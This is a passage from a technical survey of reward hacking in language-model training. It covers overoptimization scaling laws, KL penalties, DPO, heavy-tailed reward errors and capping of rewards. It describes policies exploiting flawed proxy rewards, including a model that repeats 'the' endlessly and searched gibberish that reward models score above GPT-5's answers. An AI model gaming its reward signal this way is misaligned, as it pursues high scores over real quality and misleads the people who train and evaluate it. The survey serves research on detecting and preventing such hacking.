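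The correlation with true reward was much weaker in the follow-up experiments. It was 0.41 with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, 0.26 with different initial fine-tuning, and 0.39 with another model as the true reward. Each figure is based on a handful of reward models, one of which was built to have almost no signal on half the prompts. The correlation with proxy reward was higher, at 0.66 to 0.94.

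The average spread can't be the whole explanation either. In one follow-up, they rescaled the reward models to have the same average variance within prompts. Models with higher scores on the original measure still tended to produce larger proxy gains, with a correlation of 0.94. How the spread is distributed across prompts may also matter, since prompts with little spread contribute little to the batch.

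Tests with four public reward models are more relevant to hacking, because the differences between them were not designed for the experiment. These are the results for Pythia-2.8B, with ArmoRM again as the true reward:

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Proxy gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 0.42 | 72% | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.52 | 74% | 0.29 | 0.17 |
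| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 0.53 | 74% | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 0.54 | 64% | 0.58 | 0.09 |

RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance and the largest gain in proxy reward, but it was the least accurate and produced the smallest gain in true reward. When a reward model's scores are more spread out, the policy learns faster to produce whatever scores highly, including outputs that the reward model scores highly by mistake. True reward still rose in every case, so training was inefficient but had not yet reached overoptimization.

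Multiplying the rewards by a constant is the obvious way to raise their variance, but it did not change the trends when Razin and colleagues tried it in preliminary experiments. They warn that scaling amplifies the noise in the gradient. The more basic problem is that it amplifies the signal equally, so the signal-to-noise ratio does not improve. They also used the Adam optimizer, which would have cancelled most of the change in gradient size.

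Some developers instead choose training prompts with high reward variance. *MMR1* (2025), which describes a method for training models to reason about images and text, supports this by proving that the expected improvement is at least proportional to a prompt's reward variance. However, that improvement is in the training reward, and exploits also raise the variance. In the three-response example, the exploit makes up 1% of the responses but contributes 22% of the variance. Selecting prompts this way could therefore favor those where the policy has just begun to find an exploit.

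### Does a weak signal prevent hacking or delay it?

With exact gradients, small steps and no KL penalty, smaller rewards only delay hacking, because the policy moves through the same sequence of distributions more slowly. In the three-response example, with one logit per response, the good answer's probability passes 90% at about time 9 and climbs to 98%. The exploit's probability falls to about 0.6% and is still below 1% at time 60, but it then grows rapidly and overtakes the good answer's just before time 100.

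The exploit takes so long because the growth of a response's logit depends on the response's probability as well as its advantage. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that a policy can stay near a response with a middling reward for an arbitrarily long time if the best-rewarded response is rare enough at the start. They treat this as an obstacle to learning, since the policy may get stuck on mediocre work. Here the honest response has the middling proxy reward, so the same obstacle delays the hacking.

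Suppose training stops at time 120. With rewards of the original size, the exploit is dominant by then. With rewards half as large, the policy gets only as far as it would have by time 60 with the original rewards, and it gives the good answer 98% of the time. With rewards a twentieth as large, it gets only as far as time 6 and gives the good answer about 85% of the time. For a fixed number of steps, there is therefore a best reward size, but lowering the learning rate or stopping earlier would work just as well.

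Shang and colleagues also give a guarantee about rare errors. Suppose the proxy and true rewards differ only on some set of responses, by at most Δ. Training on either reward gives nearly the same policy up to time T, with a total variation distance of at most ε (the largest difference in the probability of any event), provided that the initial probability of the set is no more than

2ε / (Δ × exp(10 B² T)),

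where B is the largest norm among the feature vectors that represent the responses. The permitted probability shrinks exponentially with training time. With B and Δ equal to 1 and ε equal to 0.01, it is about one in a million at T = 1 and one in 24 billion at T = 2. They call errors on improbable responses benign, but the theorem supports this only for short training. Halving the rewards doubles the number of steps before the guarantee runs out, without increasing how much the policy can learn in that time.

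Comparing reward models after the same number of steps can therefore be misleading, since a weak one may look safe because the policy has barely moved. Razin and colleagues also compared policies by their KL divergence from the initial policy, and the ranking changed. At a given level of true reward, the accurate, low-variance model had moved the policy significantly less than the less accurate ones, although it took more steps to get there. They also note that after long enough training with a learned proxy, the true reward levels off sooner and may fall.

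Comparing policies at the same KL distance from the reference is fairer, but policies at the same distance can still differ in how much they hack. When the good answer reaches 98% in the example, the policy is 0.84 nats from the reference. The exponentially tilted policy at that distance gives the good answer only 54% of the time and the exploit 27%. Its proxy reward is higher because it is the best policy for the proxy at that distance. A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, so with β fixed, smaller rewards can prevent hacking rather than just delay it. But if a run ends before reaching the penalized optimum, the policy may behave well because the exploit's probability grows slowly at first, and more training could undo that good behavior.

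## What happens to true quality as optimization pressure rises?

True quality usually rises, peaks and then falls as training pushes a policy further toward high proxy rewards. A smaller reward can therefore improve a run that would have gone past the peak, but it worsens a run that would have stopped short of it. Where the peak falls depends heavily on how good the proxy is.

### The gold-model experiment

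Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall using their gold model, a reward model with 6 billion parameters that stood in for the true reward. Their main policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, which they first fine-tuned on human-written answers. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. They used 90,000 of these to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters and kept the other 10,000 for testing.

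They then optimized the policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty, and scored the results with the gold model. On their scale, the starting policy's gold reward has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. Larger proxies and proxies trained on more data gave higher gold rewards. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance, and training on the same comparisons four times didn't help.

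Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than the smaller policy and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also about the same. The comparison covered only these two policy sizes.

One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a small proxy, the best of 10 answers was a sponge, which had a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, with a gold reward of 0.55. The gold model scored the pothole higher than the correct answer, so a rising gold reward doesn't prove that answers are improving either. Results for single questions are also much noisier than the averages.

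### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues fitted one formula to each method. With d as the square root of the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, the formulas are

best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d).

The β in these formulas is a fitted constant unrelated to the KL coefficient. Both α and β differ between the two methods and can depend on the proxy. For reinforcement learning, a single α worked for all proxy sizes, while β fell steadily as the proxies got larger.

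The square root can be derived by assuming that the reward is normally distributed. If its standard deviation is σ, exponential tilting with a KL coefficient λ raises the average reward by σ²/λ, at a KL divergence of σ²/(2λ²). The gain is therefore σ√(2 × KL), which is proportional to d. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that the exact gain for any distribution is λ times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. For many other distributions, the square-root formula is only an upper bound.

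To find the peak for best-of-n, set the derivative α − 2βd to zero. This gives d = α/(2β) and a gold reward of α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the derivative is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold reward equals βd. The paper shows the fitted constants only as plots, so the values in this table are illustrative:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
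| α | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| β (fitted constant) | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| d at the peak | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| KL at the peak (nats) | 6.25 | 20 |
| Gold reward at the peak | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| KL at which the whole gain is gone (nats) | 25 | 148 |

With these constants, best-of-n peaks at about 1,400 samples and would lose the whole gain only at about 200 billion. Reinforcement learning can over-optimize much more easily. In the PPO runs without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. Under the reinforcement learning formula, the gain disappears at e ≈ 2.7 times the peak distance, whatever the constants are. A run about 2.7 times as long as the best one would therefore be no better than the starting policy.

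The best distance also depends heavily on the quality of the proxy. If a better proxy lowered β from 0.2 to 0.15 in the reinforcement learning column, the best KL divergence would rise from 20 nats to 106. A limit that suits one reward model could be far too strict or too loose for another.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right at very small distances, because its slope at zero is infinite.

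KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to overoptimize. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found a similar difference in efficiency on summarization and safety tasks. Best-of-n came close to the highest reward possible at each KL divergence, while PPO and GRPO fell well short. They measured only the reward that each method was maximizing, so their result doesn't show whether any of the methods led to hacking.

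### Why the true reward falls

Random noise in the proxy isn't enough to explain the decline. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Each extra point of proxy reward then brings, on average,

Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(noise))

points of true reward. Noise makes this fraction smaller but never negative, so more optimization always helps. The decline requires errors that get worse among the highest-scoring responses. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the proxy's training data, but not at the much greater lengths that the policy reaches later. Gao and colleagues think that such failures outside the training data cause most of the decline, and that noise mainly reduces α.

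Monteiro Paes and colleagues give a formula for how much true reward a policy loses by training on the proxy instead. Each error in the proxy contributes a factor of exp(error/λ), where λ is the KL coefficient, so halving λ squares that factor. They conclude that the loss grows exponentially, but it can't keep doing so when the true reward is bounded. In the three-response example, the true reward can't fall by more than 1 point, however large the exploit's proxy reward becomes. The exponential describes how quickly the policy shifts toward overrated responses.

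### A KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues also ran PPO with several KL coefficients, using a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. The penalty made the policy stop changing sooner, but it did not improve the gold reward at any given KL divergence. They compare its effect to early stopping.

The penalty did raise the proxy reward at a given KL divergence, so it widened the gap between proxy and gold reward, as the three-response example suggests.

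If this result holds generally, smaller rewards should also act like earlier stopping, because shrinking the rewards is equivalent to strengthening the penalty. In the illustrative reinforcement learning example, a run that stops at 80 nats has a gold reward of 0.55. Smaller rewards that stopped the run at 20 nats would raise the gold reward to 0.90, but rewards so small that it stopped at 5 nats would raise it only to 0.76. In either case, the designers could have obtained an equally good policy by saving one from partway through a run with larger rewards.

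Without a KL penalty, even this effect mostly disappears under Adam, so Gao and colleagues thought that rescaling their proxy rewards before training rather than after would probably have made no difference.

They warn that the result on KL penalties could be particularly sensitive to the training settings, and some later experiments got a higher true reward with a larger KL coefficient. Ackermann and colleagues' tests of reference resets also give reason to doubt the result, because runs with similar proxy rewards ended with very different gold rewards.

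### Training directly on preferences

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. It starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with β again as the KL coefficient. Solving that formula for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + a constant.

DPO substitutes this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula, where the constant cancels, and trains the policy to maximize the probability of the recorded choices. The designers have no reward to rescale, but changing β has the same effect. With a smaller β, the policy must move further to represent the same preference.

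*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarizing Reddit posts. It used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven values of β, the penalty strength. GPT-4 judged whether the policy's summary was better than the one in the dataset. As β fell and the policy moved further, its win rate generally rose and then fell. With a weak penalty, most runs did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately. The largest model showed little or no overoptimization with IPO, which aims for a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected responses instead of rewarding ever larger margins.

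The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, with about half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted them about as well. *RePO* (2025) fitted the same logarithmic formula using a different quantity for d, the average margin between preferred and rejected responses. These fits are good evidence that performance peaks, but they are weak evidence about the cause, because a formula with two adjustable constants can match many curves of that shape.

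The cause may be different here, because DPO has no fixed reward model to exploit. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the training data do little to determine the policy's behavior on responses they don't include. Suppose a policy can give three responses, A, B and C, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. The DPO loss is minimized as long as A and B stay equally likely relative to the reference policy. They could each have a probability of 50%, or both could be close to zero, with almost all the probability on C, which nobody has rated. In a small simulated task, all three methods shifted probability toward responses outside the data.

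More pressure can still help if a run is far from the peak. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories with an online form of DPO, in which a judge model compares fresh pairs of responses throughout training. For their gold model, they trained a 32-billion-parameter model to predict Reddit votes. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the best gold Elo rating from 357 to 1,122. The improvement wasn't perfectly steady, but the smallest β did best. The KL divergence at those two points was only about 0.06 and 0.9 nats, based on smoothed estimates, so the policies were probably still on the rising part of the curve.

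Their gold ratings also call for some caution, because in one run from the same project, 94% of the stories had the same opening line at the point with the highest gold rating. Policy size also mattered more than in Gao and colleagues' experiment. With a judge that wrote out its reasoning first, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 130, the 4-billion one at around step 320, and two smaller ones near the end, at around step 460. Larger policies may learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses in fewer steps, even if the peak comes at a similar KL divergence.

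### How much data the proxy needs

More comparisons make a proxy more reliable, so they should allow a policy to move further. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, work out how much further. In their model, the true rewards of all possible responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The designers have M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats. The average gain in true reward is then at most

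σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The limit from K is the square-root bound again. M also sets a limit because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The best of m normally distributed rewards is about σ√(2 log m) above the average. Here m is about 2pM, so even someone who knew the true reward of every compared response couldn't do much better than that. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend increasing K in proportion to log(pM).

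Under this rule, the budget grows slowly with the amount of data. If p is 1 and K equals log M, the budget is 6.9 nats for 1,000 comparisons and 11.5 for 100,000. For normally distributed proxy rewards with standard deviation s, the best policy under a KL penalty has a divergence of (s/β)²/2. The two budgets therefore correspond to s/β values of 3.7 and 4.8, so a hundred times as much data justifies rewards only about 30% larger. The summarization runs by Çağatan and Akgün used an s/β of 20, which would be far too high if training reached the optimum.

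The theory predicts a plateau past the budget, but no decline. It assumes an ideal proxy that scores each response at its expected true reward given the data, so a response the data give no information about gets an average score. Maximizing such a proxy never lowers the expected true reward. The theory leaves out the confident errors that real reward models can make on unfamiliar responses.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000, and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. For each proxy, they found the value of n at which best-of-n gave the highest gold reward on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 responses per prompt. With the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak reward, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve based on log M explained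 99.0%, and did slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. Using exponential tilting instead of best-of-n made almost no difference.

This is strong evidence that the peak reward grows very slowly with the amount of data, although the square root is less certain. The fits cover the peak's height, not the KL divergence where it occurs, so the recommended budget still rests mainly on the theory.

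### The best temperature for an imperfect judge

*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2026) studies a model in which the best amount of optimization pressure can be calculated. The policy generates k answers, and a judge picks one by soft best-of-n, with probability proportional to exp(reward/T). Raising the temperature T has the same effect as scaling down every reward by the same factor.

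Each answer in their model is a number, and its reward is minus the squared distance from what the judge believes is the right answer. In a simple case, the policy's answers are normally distributed around the truly right answer with standard deviation s, and the judge's target is wrong by e. With very many samples, selection moves the average answer a fraction b of the way toward the judge's target and multiplies the variance by 1 − b. The expected squared error is

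b²e² + (1 − b)s², where b = 2s² / (T + 2s²).

Stronger selection removes more of the policy's random error but adds more of the judge's error. If e is less than about 0.71s, the best temperature is zero, which means always picking the answer with the highest reward. Otherwise the error is lowest at T = 4e² − 2s²:

| Judge's error | Best temperature | Squared error at the best temperature | Squared error when always picking the top score |
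|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5s | 0 | 0.25s² | 0.25s² |
| s | 2s² | 0.75s² | s² |
| 2s | 14s² | 0.94s² | 4s² |

Picking an answer at random gives an error of s². If the judge is wrong by 2s, always picking the answer it scores highest gives four times that error. Even at the best temperature, using the judge gives an error only 6% lower than picking at random. Making the rewards smaller prevents most of the harm from a bad judge, but it can't make the judge very useful.

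Halder and Pehlevan also derive an approximate formula for a limited number of samples, in which the best temperature again rises with the judge's error. They tested this on grade-school math problems, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct writing the answers and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model judging them. An intermediate temperature worked best, and a more detailed prompt for the judge lowered the best temperature, which they describe as qualitative agreement with the theory. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from general bounds that don't assume normally distributed answers.

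Temperature is mathematically close to reward size, but in these experiments it only affects the choice among answers from a fixed model. The same is true of the exponential tilting by Aouad and colleagues. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) multiplies a learned reward by a varying constant, but it calculates the resulting policy from a formula instead of training one. The studies that trained policies varied the number of steps or the KL coefficient. None increased the rewards while keeping the coefficient, optimizer and number of steps fixed. Their curves predict the effect of larger rewards only to the extent that larger rewards move the policy further, which depends on the KL penalty and the optimizer.

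## When do rare, very large scoring errors dominate?

Rare, very large errors dominate when the probability of a high score falls too slowly as the score increases. A policy can then gain unlimited proxy reward while barely moving from the reference policy, so a KL penalty can't rule out reward hacking at any reward scale. Ordinary samples from public reward models show little sign of such errors, but a deliberate search has found scores far above any in a random sample.

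### Light and heavy tails

The upper tail of a distribution covers its highest values. A heavy tail thins out more slowly than any decaying exponential. That is, a reward has a heavy tail if e^(at) × P(reward > t) grows without limit as t increases, for every positive a. Otherwise its tail is light. Human height has a light tail, since nobody is twice as tall as the average adult, while wealth has a heavy one, since the richest people own many thousands of times the average.

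The difference is easiest to see in the best of many draws:

| Distribution | P(score > t) | Average best of 1,000 | Average best of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (mean 0, standard deviation 1) | roughly e^(−t²/2) | 3.2 | 4.9 |
| Exponential | e^(−t) | 7.5 | 14.4 |
| Power law | t^(−2), for t ≥ 1 | 56 | 1,772 |

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, classify tails by a number θ, where the chance of exceeding t falls roughly as exp(−t^θ). A normal distribution has θ = 2 and an exponential one has θ = 1. Tails with θ below 1 are heavy, though a power law is heavier still. They prove that the average best of n draws grows no faster than (log n)^(1/θ). At θ = 0.5, increasing the number of draws from a thousand to a million can make the average best score about four times as large.

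### Catastrophic Goodhart

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. They prove that if the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the reference policy, then for any level of proxy reward and any KL budget, however small, some policy within the budget exceeds that level. The proof requires the reward to have a finite average and to depend only on the finished text. It does not require the error to be independent of the true reward.

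A second theorem shows that if the true reward has a light tail, its possible improvement shrinks to zero as the KL divergence does. Together, the theorems imply what Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart, in which a policy can have an enormous proxy reward and a true reward no better than the reference policy's.

The proof picks a high threshold t and raises the probability of scoring above it to c/t. Those responses score at least t, so the average reward rises by about c or more. The KL cost is at most about

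(c/t) × log(1 / P(reward > t)).

When the tail is heavy, the logarithm eventually grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of t, so the penalty approaches zero as the threshold rises.

In the power-law example, a score above one million has a probability of 10⁻¹². Raising that to 10⁻⁵ adds at least 10 points to the average reward. (The actual gain is about 20, because the scores above one million average two million.) The KL cost is 10⁻⁵ × log(10⁷) − 10⁻⁵, or about 0.00015 nats. With the exponential tail, a score above one million has a probability of e^(−1,000,000), so the same step costs 10⁻⁵ × 1,000,000 = 10 nats. Other thresholds show the same pattern:

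| Threshold | New probability of exceeding it | KL cost, power law (nats) | KL cost, exponential (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

Exponential tilting raises an average by a given amount with the least KL divergence. With the exponential tail, a gain of 10 takes 7.6 nats, and a limit of 0.00015 nats would allow a gain of only 0.017.

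### Scale and shape

Multiplying every reward by c changes P(reward > t) from t^(−2) to c² × t^(−2), which is still a power law with the same exponent. If the designers divide the rewards by 1,000, a policy can still gain 10 points by giving a probability of 10⁻⁵ to responses that used to score above a billion. The KL divergence for this gain rises only from 0.00015 to 0.00029 nats. With the exponential tail, the same division raises the minimum KL divergence for a 10-point gain from 7.6 to nearly 10,000 nats.

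If the designers cap the power-law scores at 100, the distribution loses its long tail, and no policy within 0.00015 nats of the reference can gain more than 0.9 points.

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows the same contrast. Its normalizing constant, Z, is the average of exp(reward/β) under the reference policy. With a heavy tail, Z is infinite for every β, so no best policy exists at any reward scale. With the exponential tail, Z is finite as long as β is greater than 1. Multiplying the rewards by c raises that threshold to c, so here a larger scale can make the penalty fail.

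KL divergence is a weak restraint here because it averages the logarithm of the change in probability, and the logarithm of a ten-million-fold increase is only 16. Zhang and colleagues recommend Rényi divergence, which averages a power of the change before taking the logarithm. With the second-order version, every power-law step in the table requires about 4.6 nats. They prove that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence bounds the proxy reward for the tails that θ describes. In their experiments, a Rényi penalty kept the proxy reward closer to the gold reward than a KL penalty did.

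The theorem about heavy tails shows that bad policies exist but does not show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the KL divergence will grow together, which leaves room for real improvement. To show that the failure can happen, they trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with PPO, using a reward model as the true reward. They made the proxy reward by adding an artificial heavy-tailed error that depended on how often "the" appeared, and they adjusted the KL penalty to target a divergence of 0.5. The model first wrote reasonable text with more uses of "the" than usual. Later it wrote "the" over and over, and the proxy reward passed one billion.

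### Harm from light-tailed errors

If the error is independent of the true reward and both have light enough tails, lowering β always helps. The factor from exponential tilting then splits in two:

exp((true reward + error)/β) = exp(true reward/β) × exp(error/β).

Because the error is independent, the second factor does not affect the distribution of the true reward. The policy earns the same true reward as if the designers had trained on the true reward directly, although it moves further from the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues prove that the true reward then grows without limit as β approaches zero, if it has no upper bound.

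They found a similar contrast when they simulated best-of-n with independent errors, using up to 65,536 samples. In most runs, the true reward had twice the standard deviation of the error. With normally distributed errors, the true reward of the top-scoring response rose steadily as the number of samples increased. With heavy-tailed errors, it usually peaked between 100 and 1,000 samples and then fell. Heavy-tailed errors can therefore do harm just by changing which response ranks first.

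El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that, with normally distributed errors, the correlation between a goal and its measure among the top-scoring options falls toward zero extremely slowly as selection gets stricter. The correlation becomes negative if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's. As a rough limit for thick-tailed errors, they suggest keeping at least a share √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options, where ρ is the overall correlation. Even with a correlation of 0.99, that means keeping at least the top 14%, about as selective as best-of-7.

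Independence is a strong assumption, and light tails offer much less protection without it. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The error is zero when the true reward is outside the range from −1 to 1, and normally distributed with a larger spread when the true reward is inside it. The error averages zero at every level of true reward. But almost all the very high scores go to mediocre responses with large errors, so the average true reward among the top scorers levels off at 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the higher responses in that range need smaller errors to reach the top.)

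Dependence can also make optimization harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyze a goal and an error that are jointly normal. For each extra point of proxy reward, the goal changes by

(Var(goal) + Cov) / (Var(goal) + Var(error) + 2 Cov),

where Cov is the covariance between goal and error. They show that the goal keeps rising if it varies more than the error. If the variances are 1 and 4 and the covariance is −1.5, however, the formula gives −0.25, so more optimization makes things steadily worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a heavy-tailed case in which large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal. The goal falls to its minimum there, and it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. The weight of the tail is therefore not a complete measure of danger.

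Kwa and colleagues attribute the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured to dependence between scoring error and true reward, because the reward models that Kwa's team examined seemed to have light tails. In the three-response example, the true reward also falls without any extreme scores.

### Measuring the tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two public reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a model based on Pythia with 1.4 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by Llama 2 7B-chat. They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions. They also used the Hill estimator, which averages the logarithms of the ratios between the highest scores and a cutoff. If the tail follows a power law, the estimate settles near a constant as the cutoff rises.

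The Pythia model's scores for random tokens were close to normal. Starling's were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. On text generated by Llama, which is more relevant to training, Starling's scores were approximately normal and the Hill estimate never stabilized. Kwa and colleagues concluded that the reward models were consistent with light tails, and that the models' errors probably had light tails too.

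A sample of 16,000 responses gives little information about responses much rarer than one in 16,000, and the million-point scores in the power-law example had a probability of one in a trillion. Kwa and colleagues therefore also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. Llama would write the highest-scoring sequence they found with a probability of about e^(−1,340). A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points of average reward, and its KL divergence from Llama would be 13.35 nats. Under exponential tilting, such a sequence would become more likely than ordinary responses only with β below 0.002. The search was not exhaustive, so worse errors could exist.

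Tail estimates may still help in deciding how far to trust high scores on a particular prompt. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) applies the Hill estimator to the candidate responses for each prompt and selects among them more cautiously when the tail is heavy. This method generally beat fixed selection rules on math, multiple-choice and human-preference tests. But it scales rewards to between 0 and 1, and the paper uses "heavy" to mean that many responses score near the maximum, so the results don't show that reward models have heavy tails in the sense used here.

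### What a search can find

More recent reward models make much larger errors when someone trains a model to look for them. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, used reinforcement learning without a KL penalty to produce meaningless text that reward models score highly. One target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of reward models. They tried two versions of the search against each of two reward models and compared the gibberish with GPT-5's answers to the same 100 prompts:

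| Text | Average score, Llama-based model | Average score, Qwen-based model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | 8.12 |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | −7.94 |
| Gibberish, first search | 33.64 | 16.86 |
| Gibberish, second search | 43.78 | 14.81 |

The Llama-based model scored all 800 responses from the second search higher than GPT-5's answers. On a prompt for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, it gave 43.75 to a jumble of repeated programming terms and fragments of several languages, and 30.63 to GPT-5's story.

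Sampling would almost certainly have missed these errors. The Llama-based model scored none of the random sequences higher than GPT-5's answers, and even parts of the successful gibberish looked harmless. The first search's responses averaged more than 30 at the full 2,048 tokens, but only about 7 when the researchers cut them to 1,792.

Such high scores are still compatible with a light tail. The spread of the random sequences' scores suggests a standard deviation of about 0.6 for a given prompt, which puts 43.78 more than 70 standard deviations above their average. In a normal distribution, a score that high has a probability of about 10⁻¹²⁰⁰. But there are more than 10^10,000 possible sequences of 2,048 tokens, so even a normal distribution would allow a vast number of sequences to score that high. An optimizer may therefore find extreme scores even when a light tail makes them rare in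 a random sample.

During ordinary training, the danger also depends on how likely the reference policy is to produce the exploit. If that probability were e^(−1,340), as for the Starling sequence, an exploit with a 26-point advantage would overtake ordinary responses only if β were below about 0.02. With a penalty that weak, or none at all, the main protection is that the policy may never sample the exploit or anything close to it. The gibberish experiments don't show how often this protection fails, because the researchers designed the search to produce text that an ordinary policy would hardly ever write.

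### Hidden-state norms and the sum-to-zero penalty

One possible source of extreme scores is the way reward models learn. A reward model converts a response into a long list of numbers, called its hidden state, and multiplies it by a list of weights. The reward equals

length of the weight vector × length of the hidden state × cosine of the angle between them.

*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that the length of the weight vector stays close to 1 during training, so training widens the gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses mainly by changing the hidden states. Hong and colleagues argue that the resulting spread in the hidden states' lengths, or norms, is the main reason reward models do worse on unfamiliar responses.

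Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization, adds a penalty to the loss:

λ × (average reward in the batch)².

They describe it as a penalty on outliers, but the formula penalizes outliers only indirectly. A batch with scores of 10, −10, 3 and −3 averages zero, so it incurs no penalty. Over many random batches, the penalty discourages pairs in which both scores are high or both are low, which the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't restrict. The penalty doesn't directly limit the gap between the two scores in a pair.

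Hong and colleagues trained reward models on 51,200 pairs labeled by ArmoRM, their gold model. They measured agreement with its rankings by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On new prompts, an ordinary reward model scored 0.705 on responses from language models represented in its training data, but 0.587 on responses from other models. The penalty gave the best agreement in all their tests. A loss that pushed scores further apart reduced accuracy, which supports their explanation. But removing score size from the loss altogether also made the results worse, so score size evidently carries some useful information.

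With an 8-billion-parameter reward model, the strongest penalty raised accuracy on difficult comparisons from 47.8% to 55.7% but lowered it on easy ones from 88.4% to 81.9%. Overall accuracy stayed at about 70%. Hong and colleagues used a weaker penalty when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with reinforcement learning. Its average response length was 1,337, compared with 2,180 for a policy trained on an ordinary reward model, and its win rate on a chat benchmark that adjusts for length was 9.02%, compared with 8.41%. The shorter answers suggest less padding, but the gain in quality is small. Hong and colleagues did not test whether the penalty makes the tail of the rewards lighter or protects against a search for gibberish.

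## Does capping or squashing rewards reduce hacking?

Capping or squashing rewards can reduce hacking when exploits score higher than honest responses, because it removes or shrinks the extra reward for the highest scores. A cap works best when it is set at the highest score an honest response can reach. Some of the benefit in published experiments probably comes from making all rewards smaller, which has the same effect as a stronger KL penalty.

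### Clipped rewards in Atari games

Reward clipping became common in reinforcement learning for reasons unrelated to hacking. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced DQN (deep Q-network), a program that learned to play Atari video games by predicting the future reward of each possible action. Because the size of scores varies greatly between games, the researchers counted every gain in score as 1 and every loss as −1 during training. This let them use the same learning rate for all seven games they tested. However, as *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) points out, the agent then can't distinguish a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000.

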